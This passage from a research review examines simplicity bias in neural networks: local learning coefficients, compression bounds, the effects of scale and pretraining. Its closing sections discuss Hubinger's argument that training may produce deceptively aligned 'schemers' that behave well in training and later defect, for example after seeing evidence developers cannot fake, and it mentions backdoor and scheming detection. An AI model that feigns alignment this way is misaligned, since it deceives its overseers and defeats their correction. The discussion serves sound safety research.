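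Scherlis and Belrose don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. The ranking could also be wrong, because random directions can line up with the flat axes of a small region and make it look large, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* points out. The method covers only the region reachable by straight lines from one trained network, whereas a prior over functions would have to add up the volumes of all regions whose networks compute the same function. Their largest model has about a thousandth as many weights as the larger Olmo 3 model.

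### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory is Sumio Watanabe's account of Bayesian learning in models where many weight settings give the same function. It describes how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss approaches zero. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, give the law as

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is at most ε above the minimum, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. In the earlier example with two weights, the loss depends only on w₁ + 2w₂, so the low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, which gives λ = 1/2. If the data determined both weights, λ would be 1. A solution with a lower λ is simpler in the sense that the data constrain fewer directions.

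Unlike sharpness, λ stays the same when a unit's weights are rescaled without changing the function. This follows from a proof, cited in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), that smooth changes of coordinates do not change λ.

A Bayesian learner gives each region of weight space a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

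Here n is the number of training examples and L is the lowest average loss in the region. The second term arises because, with n examples, differences in loss of about 1/n are detectable, so only weights whose loss is within ε = 1/n of the minimum remain plausible. These weights occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 2.01 and λ = 100, while solution B has a loss of 2.00 and λ = 200:

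| Training examples | F for A | F for B | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21,021 | 21,842 | A |
| 100,000 | 202,151 | 202,303 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 2,011,382 | 2,002,763 | B |

The preference switches from A to B at about 117,000 examples, where A's extra loss of 0.01n overtakes B's complexity penalty of 100 log n. If the losses were equal, the posterior would favor A at every n, and each unit of difference in λ would multiply the odds by n. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as determining which algorithm the Bayesian posterior favors among alternatives with equal loss. A forecast of implicit bias needs this comparison, provided that real training behaves like the Bayesian learner.

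To estimate λ, researchers let the weights wander randomly around their trained values, with one force pulling them toward low loss and another toward the starting point. They then scale the average rise in loss to get the estimate. Urdshals and colleagues applied this method to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. As a check, they rounded the weights more and more coarsely and recorded the fewest levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98), which suggests that the estimates capture some aspect of the model's complexity. But the comparison follows each model through training, during which both numbers grow, so it doesn't test whether λ can rank two different solutions to the same task. They also caution that the estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and that nobody knows the true λ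 of a large transformer.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites related work on a reward model with 9 billion weights but reports a serious problem with the sampler in Pythia-1B. The sampler moved each weight by several times the weight's own size under the standard pull toward the starting point, and changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the estimate reflected only the pull.

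They instead restricted the samples to weights that preserved the predictions, and studied the model's 144 attention heads and feedforward blocks one at a time on a bracket-matching task. When a component's curvature changed during training, the model's reliance on that component tended to change too, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this was a trend shared by the whole model. Exact values of the local learning coefficient are still unavailable even for far smaller networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds for cases that an earlier formula does not cover.

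### Skalse's criticism

Joar Skalse, who co-wrote *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argued in his 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalize. It shows that a Bayesian learner favors solutions with low λ, but not that those solutions suit real data.

A small model illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a curve has a straight term and a bent term, and each term's coefficient depends on one weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. If the coefficient equals the weight, it falls within 0.001 of zero 0.1% of the time. If it equals the cube of the weight, it falls in that range 10% of the time. Cubing only the bent term's weight therefore biases the model toward straight lines, while cubing only the straight term's weight has the opposite effect. Singular learning theory describes both models equally well, but we can learn which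 bias helps only from the data. Pakman and colleagues make a similar complaint about volume. They call it either tautological or ill-defined as a basic explanation of generalization, because generalizing well also depends on the test data.

One reply is that λ measures simplicity relative to a particular network, so researchers have to find out which functions count as simple for each architecture. Urdshals and colleagues build this into their theory, where a function has a short code if it takes up a lot of the given network's weight space. This addresses the objection that the theory uses the wrong notion of simplicity, but it also means that researchers cannot determine which behaviors are simple from the theory alone.

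The theory also describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a great deal of data, not a network trained with Adam or Muon. But Ji and colleagues cite several studies of conventionally trained small transformers in which the estimated λ marked stages of learning. These results support λ as a description of training, but they don't establish that training selects solutions according to the free-energy formula.

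### Compression bounds

Compressing a model by any method gives an upper bound on its complexity, since its shortest description can be no longer than the compressed file. Compression also limits overfitting, because a model with a short description can memorize little of its training data.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, turned this into a guarantee for Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The main quantity is the description length per training token,

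C ≈ (N/D) b ln 2,

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits kept per weight. The largest term in the bound on extra loss is C times the loss of a random guess. In a typical case, with 20 tokens per weight, 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the loss on new text exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats.

The training loss is around 2 nats and random guessing scores about 10.8, so the bound is informative but far too loose to separate two good models. A deeper problem is that the measure of length depends only on the model's size and the precision of its weights, so two models that match on both get the same length whatever they have learned. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) also notes that such guarantees apply to the compressed model and may not hold for the original.

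*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the training process instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. A teacher, usually a similar model training on real data, picks candidates so that the chosen text follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on the chosen text. The receiver needs only the list of picks to repeat the training and obtain the same student.

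Encoding a pick takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between teacher and student. If the student gives two continuations equal probability and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, a pick takes about 0.53 bits. Once the two models agree, it takes almost none. An older method, prequential coding, uses the model's improving predictions to transmit the actual training data. It would still need about 0.47 bits per example after the model had learned these probabilities perfectly, because the data would still be random.

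With 20 training tokens per weight, requential coding needs about 1 bit per weight. For models with billions of weights, it gives tighter guarantees than 4-bit rounding would, even if the rounding didn't worsen the model's performance. The code length also differs between models of the same size that have learned different amounts. But finding it takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training, or 1.3 times if the developer has saved the teacher's intermediate versions. The code describes the student, which only approximates the teacher, and its length still includes information that the student has since forgotten.

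*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a related quantity from the training run limits a model's description length. On two sets of small photographs, the quantity had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test error. In the theorem, a model is simple if the training algorithm tends to produce it. This definition is sensible for explaining generalization, but to use it, a forecaster would already have to know which models the algorithm tends to produce.

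### The case that no usable prior exists

Many arguments about simplicity appeal to Kolmogorov complexity. No algorithm can compute it in general, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which shorter candidates eventually finish running. Compression gives an upper bound, but if behavior A compresses to 100 bits and behavior B to 120, B could still have the shorter program.

The answer also depends on the reference language. Suppose the shortest programs for A and B are 100 and 120 bits long in one language. A prior that halves with every bit then favors A by about a million to one. In a second language that has a built-in command for B, the lengths might be 105 and 15 bits, and the same prior favors B by about 10^27 to one. A standard theorem shows that an object's shortest program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that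 translates between the languages. This constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can easily exceed the difference in program length between two candidate goals.

Ordinary programming languages are also poor guides to what is simple for a network. A program that copies its input takes one line, but a fully connected network that learns to copy binary numbers from odd examples only will often fail on even numbers. The last bit is always 1 in those examples, so the data doesn't show that the last output depends on the last input. A language suited to a frontier model would have to reflect its architecture, its optimizer and everything it learned in pretraining, and nobody has written one down.

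Simon and colleagues consider it an open question whether networks minimize any precise measure of complexity and, if they do, in which settings they do so exactly.

Kernel theory can describe a network's bias precisely, but in terms that are hard to connect with behavior. For weights near a given point, the neural tangent kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. In the two-weight model, it is the dot product of the two inputs. The kernel is 5 for (1, 2) with itself and 4 for (1, 2) with (2, 1). A model that starts at zero and learns to output 5 on (1, 2) therefore outputs 4 on (2, 1), as in the earlier table. For a larger network, the kernel gives a list of basic patterns and how fast the network learns each one.

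Quintin Pope, who reviewed 16 papers on the inductive biases of gradient descent, says researchers can easily rank these patterns by frequency, meaning how rapidly the output varies with the input, but would find it much harder to rank them by how much they incline a network toward "liking geese". He sees the difficulty of translating kernels into terms like values, deception or power-seeking as the main obstacle to using the theory in alignment.

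### Relative and local measurements

Optimists can accept most of this and still expect useful forecasts, because predicting which of two behaviors a network will learn requires only knowing which is easier for that network to learn, not an absolute prior. Pope notes evidence that the kernel can rank tasks by how easily a network learns them even when it predicts overall performance badly, so noisy estimates might be enough. Pope suggests studying the kernels of pretrained language models, where training has probably made meaningful behaviors easier to learn, but had found no paper that did so.

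Local measurements have had some success at telling trained models apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the local learning coefficient can capture differences in complexity between models with similar training loss. Scherlis and Belrose could distinguish their spoiled network from the normal one by its volume, using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. They hope such methods will eventually help find backdoors or scheming. This would be a valuable way to diagnose a trained model, but it would not forecast what training will produce.

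The best evidence that a forecast is possible comes from Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. Their networks had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5, and could use its shape, its color or a watermark at the edge of the image. To find the description length of each rule, they trained networks on data in which only that feature carried information, and added up the extra loss before the network had learned it. A rule that networks learn from few examples therefore counts as simple. The theory predicts that a network trained on N examples will use the rule with the smallest total of

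description length + N × loss per example.

If a color rule takes 50 bits to describe and leaves a loss of 0.5 bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,050 bits and leaves 0.3, networks should switch from color to shape at 1,000/0.2 = 5,000 examples. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and actual switching points correlated at 0.976.

This prior meets all three criteria for tractability on a small image task. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the learner, but that is an advantage here because the learner is the system whose behavior they want to predict. The experiment did not cleanly test rules that fit equally well, because the competing rules differed in how well they predicted the labels. It was also limited because the researchers knew the candidate features in advance and could isolate each one.

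A convincing test on a language model would start with pairs of rules that agree on every fine-tuning example. For instance, if the question and an attached document are always in the same language during training, the model could learn to answer in the language of either one. Researchers would fine-tune copies of one pretrained model on examples that isolate each rule, measure the description length or λ of each solution, and publish a ranking of the rules by that measure. They would then fine-tune fresh copies on the ambiguous examples, with several random seeds and more than one optimizer, and test which rule the models followed when the question and document were in different languages.

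The ranking would have to outperform a simpler method, such as checking which rule the pretrained model already tends to follow. It would also have to hold for new pairs of rules and for larger models without adjusting the measure. Success would show that relative measurements can predict some behaviors even if nobody finds an absolute prior.

Goals would be harder to test than rules about language. To measure a rule's description length, researchers need examples that isolate it. A model that behaves well for strategic reasons could give the same answers as an honest one on every available example. Nobody knows how to build a dataset that isolates the motive.

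## Whether simplicity bias changes with model size and pretraining

The most precise measurements of simplicity bias come from small networks that start from random weights. Frontier models are far larger, and fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights. The small-network results can help predict how these models behave only if size and pretraining leave the bias unchanged or change it in a known way. Some researchers think the bias grows stronger as models get larger. The evidence is hard to interpret, partly because "simplicity bias" refers to at least three different quantities.

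### Three quantities with one name

An untrained network's preference is how strongly random weights favor simple functions over complex ones. The sampling experiments on seven-bit functions measured this. Complexity at equal loss applies to trained networks. If two of them fit the data equally well, one may compute a simpler function than the other. Cue choice is which cue a network relies on after training on data where an easy cue and a hard cue both predict the label. It shows up when the two cues disagree on new inputs, as with the bright pixel and the digit.

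In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built artificial data in which each cue is a number. They defined a cue's complexity as the fewest linear pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as accurately as that cue allows. The easy cue needs one threshold, while a typical hard cue needs four, because the two classes alternate across five bands of its values. To find out which cues a trained network relied on, the researchers shuffled a cue's values among the test inputs. Shuffling the easy cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the hard cues together barely changed it. The networks relied on the easy cue even when noise made it less accurate than the hard ones.

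The three quantities can move in different directions. Suppose a larger network follows the easy cue on most inputs and memorizes the training examples that contradict it. It relies more on the easy cue, but it computes a more complex function because the function includes the exceptions. Pretraining could change cue choice, but not the preference of an untrained network.

### Evidence that the bias grows with size

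Huh et al. (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, make the most direct claim about simplicity bias and model size: "the bigger the model, the stronger the bias". They use it to help explain why separately trained models seem to represent the world in increasingly similar ways. Many functions fit the same data, and a stronger bias toward simple ones would leave fewer that large models are likely to learn.

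The paper cites earlier work for the bias itself and reports no experiment that varies model size and measures the simplicity of the result. It also offers two other explanations for the growing similarity between models' representations. Larger models may get closer to the best representation, and models that train on more tasks have fewer representations that work for all of them. Similar representations would therefore not show that simplicity bias had increased.

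One of the works they cite, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023), tests GPT-3 models of different sizes on number sequences. The sequences come from short formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it. The probability that the models gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. The largest model, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

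Goldblum and co-workers also tested randomly initialized GPT-2 networks. They generated one sequence of ten binary symbols from each network and measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The two constant sequences are the simplest by this measure, and a fair coin would produce one of them about once in 512 tries. The untrained networks gave exponentially more probability to simple sequences than to complex ones, and this bias was even stronger in pretrained GPT-2 models.

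These results show that untrained language models prefer simple outputs, but the difference between model sizes has another explanation. Number sequences in real text often follow simple rules, so a model that has learned its training text better should give such sequences more probability. The larger GPT-3 models were better language models, and the comparison did not match them on loss. Simple outputs also don't imply a simple function, since a model that has memorized an encyclopedia computes a very complex function but can still continue 2, 4, 6 with 8.

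Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared different sizes of Chronos, a family of forecasting models that turn numerical data into tokens and predict them much as a language model predicts text. Each test began with a straight line or a single wave and had two possible continuations, a simple one that extended the pattern and a complex one that added more waves. They measured the difference in complexity as the number of bits needed to specify the extra waves. If each wave takes 3 bits for its frequency, 4 for its height and 4 for its timing, two extra waves take 22 bits.

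The researchers counted how often a model gave the simple continuation more probability. By design, this happened about half the time when the continuations were equally complex and nearly always when the difference in complexity was very large. Between these extremes, the large Chronos model consistently favored the simple continuation more often than the smaller ones did. The exact shape of the curves means little because the researchers varied the noise and the strength of the extra waves along with the complexity, but they did this for every model size.

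A more serious problem is that the history contained little or no sign of the extra waves, so the simple continuation was also the better forecast. The large model's advantage could reflect greater forecasting skill rather than a stronger preference for simplicity among equally good answers. Yu and colleagues also found that the attention matrices of pretrained Chronos models are compressible, and concluded that the larger matrices mostly add redundancy. That result is closer to a measurement of the learned function's complexity, but again the models did not have equal loss. In the grammar experiments described earlier, larger models transferred better at equal loss, but the researchers measured flatness, not complexity.

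### Whether large models converge

The evidence on similar representations also has problems. Huh and colleagues compared a vision model with a language model using captioned images. For each image, they listed its nearest neighbors, the other images that the vision model represents most similarly. They did the same for the captions in the language model and counted how many neighbors the two lists shared. Better language models shared more neighbors with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. With lists of ten, that is about 1.6 shared neighbors. Unrelated lists would share about 0.1 if the collection holds 1,024 items.

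Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two reasons larger models can look more similar to each other even when they aren't. Many similarity measures give even unrelated representations a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so the best match is more likely to be high by chance.

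To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recomputed the best match each time. If c is the score that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is

(s − c) / (1 − c),

or zero if the original score s is below c. A score of 0.40 with c = 0.25 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Linear CKA, a common measure, compares the whole pattern of similarities among the inputs. Its correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. The correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on distances or on the overall arrangement.

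In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) dispute the part about overall arrangement. Counting shared neighbors uses only the identity of the linked items, while CKA uses numerical similarities, so the earlier comparison changed the type of information as well as the scale. They built a global measure that uses only identities. For each model, it finds the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total distance, then counts how many links two models share. After the same correction, this score also generally rose with model ability.

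Agreement weakened when You and colleagues required the distances to match as well. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the two models' rescaled distances and a smaller τ is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 at τ = 1 but only 0.00007 at τ = 0.01. The stricter settings therefore demand agreement to within about 1% or better, and models could fail that test and still have broadly similar distances.

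Both papers provide evidence of some growing agreement between models, but neither measures simplicity. Models may agree on which items are related because their data describe the same world.

### Larger models and easy cues

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (Bell and Sagun, 2023) reports that Sagawa and co-workers found that larger networks typically relied more on spurious cues and made more errors on the worst-performing group. The effect reversed as the groups in the training data became more balanced. The first result fits the claim that simplicity bias grows with model size, but here the stronger bias is harmful.

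Bell and Sagun studied a related effect in data with equal group sizes and no built-in misleading cue. They combined an easy image task, telling flowers from aquatic mammals, with a harder one, telling medium-sized mammals from carnivores. They measured the accuracy gap between the two tasks when one network learned both, and divided it by the gap when a separate network learned each. A ratio above 1 means joint training favored the easy task.

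Over many such pairs, the image network ResNet-18 had a ratio of 1.19, so a gap of 10 percentage points would become about 12. Widening the network brought the ratio close to 1, so in this case a larger network favored easy examples less. LeNet, a much simpler network, had a ratio of 0.84, but it may have been too weak to learn either task well. The ratio also changed during training and peaked early. If two sizes are compared after the same number of steps, a difference in learning speed could therefore look like a difference in bias.

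Language models may show a similar rise and fall. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether they can work out from "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt" who provided the receipt. During training, a model first answered at random, then relied on shallow heuristics, and then judged more accurately. Mid-sized models scored very differently on different versions of the same question, and larger models did this less. If reliance on heuristics first rises and then falls with size, two studies can reach opposite conclusions just because they compare different sizes.

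### Masked-language pretraining

Ting-Rui Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, examined how pretraining affects which cues a model relies on. In masked-language pretraining, a model learns to fill in hidden words from the words around them. One test was hate-speech detection, where words such as "gay" or "black" are an easy but unreliable cue because they appear often in hateful posts. The rest of the post is more reliable but harder to learn from.

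Suppose half of all posts are hateful, and an identity word appears in 80% of the hateful posts and 20% of the others. The word alone gives the right label 80% of the time. Now suppose a pretrained model can estimate from the context how likely the word is to appear, and the estimate is 0.8 for every hateful post and 0.2 for every other post. This estimate gives the right label every time and is just as simple to use as the word.

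Chiang proves more generally that if the context determines the label and the estimate is perfect, the estimate carries at least as much information about the label as the word does. This is because once the estimate is known, the word adds no information about the context, and so none about the label. Chiang also shows that some learning algorithm can learn from the estimate about as fast as from the word, but the proofs don't guarantee that a neural network will do so.

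Each model was pretrained on the text of its task and then trained on the labels. The table gives the false-positive rate on posts with harmless identity words and the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) for recognizing names that never appeared in training.

| Pretraining | False positives | F1 on unseen names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 38.7 |
| Ordinary masking | 25.1% | 56.5 |
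| Same number of random words left unmasked | 25.7% | 56.5 |
| Misleading words never masked | 32.5% | 53.2 |

The last two rows test the proposed mechanism, because the same number of words was hidden on average in both. Pretraining helped more when the model had to predict the misleading words, as the theory implies. But most of the improvement remained when it didn't have to predict them, so the mechanism accounts for about a third of the drop in false positives and a fifth of the gain on names. Overall accuracy on hate speech hardly changed, so it could not have been used to detect that the model now depended less on the identity words.

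### Training data and the choice between grammar rules

Changing the data can also change which of two rules a network learns. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question: a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, and the hierarchical rule of English, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

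Every training question fit both rules. The researchers varied only a second task, which was to copy statements unchanged. In one version, the copied statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like "who doesn't sing" above, which linguists call center embedding. In another, extra clauses came only at the end of the statements. A third version had no copying task.

All the models answered ordinary test questions perfectly. Without center-embedded statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement was center-embedded, the runs strongly favored the hierarchical rule. With a mix of center-embedded and other statements, some runs settled on one rule or the other, depending on the random seed, while others kept switching between them.

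Qin and colleagues argue that center embedding forces a model to track which verb belongs to which subject, and that a tree structure does this more efficiently than a rule about nearby words. A model that already uses such a structure to copy sentences needs little more to form questions correctly. The linear rule is shorter to describe on its own, but it may not be the simpler addition to what the model has learned.

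The diversity of the training data matters as well as its grammar. With few distinct sentence structures, the models memorized individual patterns instead of following either rule. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes a related result by Kawata and co-workers. Transformers trained on data with little diversity learned a shortcut based on position. As diversity increased, the learned strategy switched sharply to searching the context for matching content, which also works on unfamiliar inputs.

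### Pretraining as the prior for fine-tuning

Language-model pretraining resembles the copying task on a huge scale. The model learns structures and concepts before fine-tuning begins, and these affect which rule it can most easily fit to the fine-tuning examples. The pretrained model therefore acts as the prior for fine-tuning, and a rule is "simple" if it is close to what the model has already learned.

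This can happen without any change in the optimizer, as a small example shows. Suppose we freeze a model and train a new output layer on two of its features, one for surface form and one for grammar. On every training example, the surface feature equals the label (1 or −1) and the grammar feature equals b times the label. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent finds the smallest-norm weights that fit the labels, so each feature contributes to the output in proportion to its squared size.

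If b is 0.1, the grammar feature supplies about 1% of the output, and the classifier follows surface form whenever the two disagree. If pretraining raises b to 2, the grammar feature supplies 80%, and the classifier follows grammar. The bias toward short weights is the same in both cases, but pretraining changes which rule has the short weights. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, pretraining adds built-in commands to the reference language. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the features themselves, so a full account would be more complicated.

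Pretraining can even make complex functions easier to learn. *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias* (2026) compared how GPT-2 models pretrained on text and models starting from scratch learned to classify images. When the labels were completely random, the pretrained models quickly reached high training accuracy, while the others learned more slowly and leveled off much lower. No simple rule generates random labels, so a stronger general preference for simplicity can't explain the result. Pretraining may have moved the weights into a range where any task is easier to fit, which would have little to do with concepts.

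*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) looks for the influence of pretraining in a fine-tuned language model, the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3. A bias here is a strong tendency to give one particular answer. Supervised fine-tuning raised the total proportion of biases from 17.8% to 35.8%. The more robust a bias was to reframing of the prompt, the more often its answer matched the one the pretrained model already favored. For less robust biases, the answer was often new, and repeated patterns in the fine-tuning data explained it.

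We would expect this if pretraining acts as a prior, but the evidence is correlational. In the examples that the paper traces to training data, fine-tuning had also reinforced the robust answers, so pretraining may not be the only cause. Forecasting with "close to what the model has learned" also requires a way to measure closeness. Candidates include the distance between weights, the number of examples needed to teach a rule, and the probability the model already assigns to an answer, but these may rank two rules differently.

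### Measuring a pretrained model's bias directly

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, measure this kind of prior by teaching a pretrained model many small tasks and studying how it extrapolates, a method they call an inductive bias probe. The probe starts from a proposed "world model", a rule for which inputs share the same underlying state. In the board game Othello, for example, the state is the position of the pieces, and different sequences of moves can lead to the same position.

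In the simplest version, the researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a few labeled inputs. They repeat this with new random labels and calculate two scores:

R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that has learned the proposed states should give matching predictions for inputs that share a state (high R) and often give different predictions for inputs from different states (high D). Both scores are necessary because a model that always answers 0 gets a perfect R but a D of zero. For tasks with numerical outputs, a more general version measures how well the prediction for one input can be inferred from the prediction for another, and compares the result with that of an ideal learner that knows the true states.

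One test used a transformer trained on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen, but the probe found little bias toward Newtonian mechanics. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the data they used. In Othello, the models tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by the full board. Legal moves are what a model needs to predict the next token, so it could treat two different boards with the same legal moves alike.

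These models had learned a prior from pretraining, but good predictions on the pretraining task did not reveal which one. Anyone who assumed that Newton's law was the simplest explanation of the orbits would have wrongly predicted the results of fine-tuning. The probe was more useful, because models that scored better on it also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same states. But researchers have to propose the states and choose the small tasks in advance. The experiments used models trained on a single domain, so they don't show what a general language model would do.

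### Which findings conflict

Several results appear to conflict because the studies measured different things or used different tasks and cues. Goldblum and colleagues found that pretraining strengthened the preference for simple sequences, while Chiang found that it weakened reliance on easy cues. The first result concerns what a model writes, and the second concerns which evidence it uses. Chiang's explanation also depends on simplicity bias, because it holds that pretraining helps by making the better cue easy to use. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored the hard cues, while many of Qin and colleagues' models learned the harder rule, but only Qin and colleagues' models had a second task that required the harder structure. The results on width differ partly because Sagawa and colleagues used misleading cues and Bell and Sagun did not.

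Gröger et al. and You et al. agree that distances converge less than neighbors do, but they draw opposite conclusions about whether the global arrangement converges. Huh et al.'s claim that larger models always have a stronger simplicity bias conflicts with Bell and Sagun's result on width if the claim covers the tendency to favor easy examples. Huh et al. may have meant only the complexity of functions that fit the data equally well. Testing that narrower claim would require models of several sizes with the same data and loss, and one measure of complexity that applies to all of them. None of the studies discussed here made that comparison.

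## The simplicity argument for deceptive alignment

The studies of model size leave open whether larger networks have a stronger simplicity bias, but some forecasts about the goals of future AI systems rely on such a bias. One of the most detailed is *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the edited transcript of a talk by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Hubinger argues that standard training will by default produce deceptively aligned models, or schemers, which behave well in training so that they can pursue a different goal later. When a reader asked for numbers, Hubinger estimated a probability of about 90% that deceptive alignment would eventually appear if developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments, and about 70% for language modeling, but warned against taking these figures too seriously.

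### Why inductive bias would decide

The first premise is that, during training, a capable schemer does whatever an aligned model would do. Both then have the same loss, so inductive bias has to determine which one training finds. Hubinger illustrates this with an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a network learns to tell blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. Sorting by color and sorting by shape work equally well until someone swaps the colors. Hubinger says the swap always shows that the network has learned color.

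A commenter, TurnTrout, replied that such results depend more on the data than on which rule is easier to implement. TurnTrout wrote that image networks often rely on texture because developers train them on small random crops that preserve texture but not shape, and that networks learn to use shape when the crops are more natural. Hubinger answered that the data and the inductive bias are both essential to the result. The digit and bright-pixel experiments are consistent with this, since the preferred cue depended on both the optimizer and the pixel's brightness. The color example shows that something besides the loss selects the rule, but it doesn't let us predict which rule will win.

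The argument partly assumes that the models behave identically. Hubinger assumes training so varied that a model can do well only if it fully understands what its developers want. In one experiment, a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right edge of the screen learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Developers can fix this by moving the coin. Hubinger supposes that after enough such corrections, every remaining model understands the intended goal, and the models differ only in why they act on it. Further tests might not expose a schemer, because it could wait for evidence that developers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factor.

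Implicit-bias theory supports the conditional part of this premise. If two solutions have the same loss, the training procedure determines which one the model reaches, as the example with two weights showed. No theorem shows that a schemer and an aligned model would reach the same loss.

### Three kinds of model

Hubinger compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly in training, using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God, Martin Luther because he wants to do whatever it says, and Blaise Pascal because he fears hell.

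| Kind of model | Person in the analogy | Why it behaves well in training | What its goal has to specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | Jesus | It has the intended goal | The whole intended goal |
| Corrigibly aligned | Luther | It wants to find out what its developers intend and do that | A pointer to the intended goal |
| Deceptively aligned | Pascal | Good behavior protects a different goal | Any long-term goal |

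Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) adds a kind of model that this list leaves out, one that wants only a high reward on its current task and has no plans beyond it. Such a model would also do well in training, so schemers could be simpler than both aligned kinds and still not be the most likely result. Hubinger considers a literal desire for reward unlikely because "reward" is ambiguous. It could mean the value of a formula or the contents of certain transistors, for instance, and further training would distinguish between these.

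### Path dependence

Hubinger acknowledges that "we don't understand machine learning (ML) inductive biases very well", so he makes the argument twice, under two simplified accounts of how training works. Three years later, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, still called inductive biases poorly understood.

The accounts differ in path dependence, which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of training. If path dependence is high, what a network learns early affects what it can easily learn later, and similar runs can end with different algorithms. If it is low, similar runs end with essentially the same algorithm. The inductive bias may then have a "closed form", meaning someone could inspect two finished circuits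 and tell which one training is more likely to produce, perhaps just by counting connections. An argument from simplicity alone works only if the bias has this form.

Hubinger's evidence for high path dependence is that copies of the language model BERT generalized very differently after fine-tuning on the same data, and that reinforcement-learning runs succeed or fail depending on the random seed. The evidence for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training data eventually finds an exact general solution, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that training resembles random sampling. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence.

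Carlsmith points out that these findings don't correspond neatly to the two accounts. Random sampling would also give a different network on each draw, so variation between runs is compatible with the results of Mingard and colleagues. Grokking could end at an algorithm that depends on the order of learning. A member of Hubinger's audience also reported that it didn't happen without weight decay, which is an explicit penalty. The theorem of Lyu, Jin and colleagues also allows the reverse of grokking, a late switch to a solution that generalizes worse. Hebbar and Hubinger acknowledge that they group several properties under "path dependence" without proof that these occur together.

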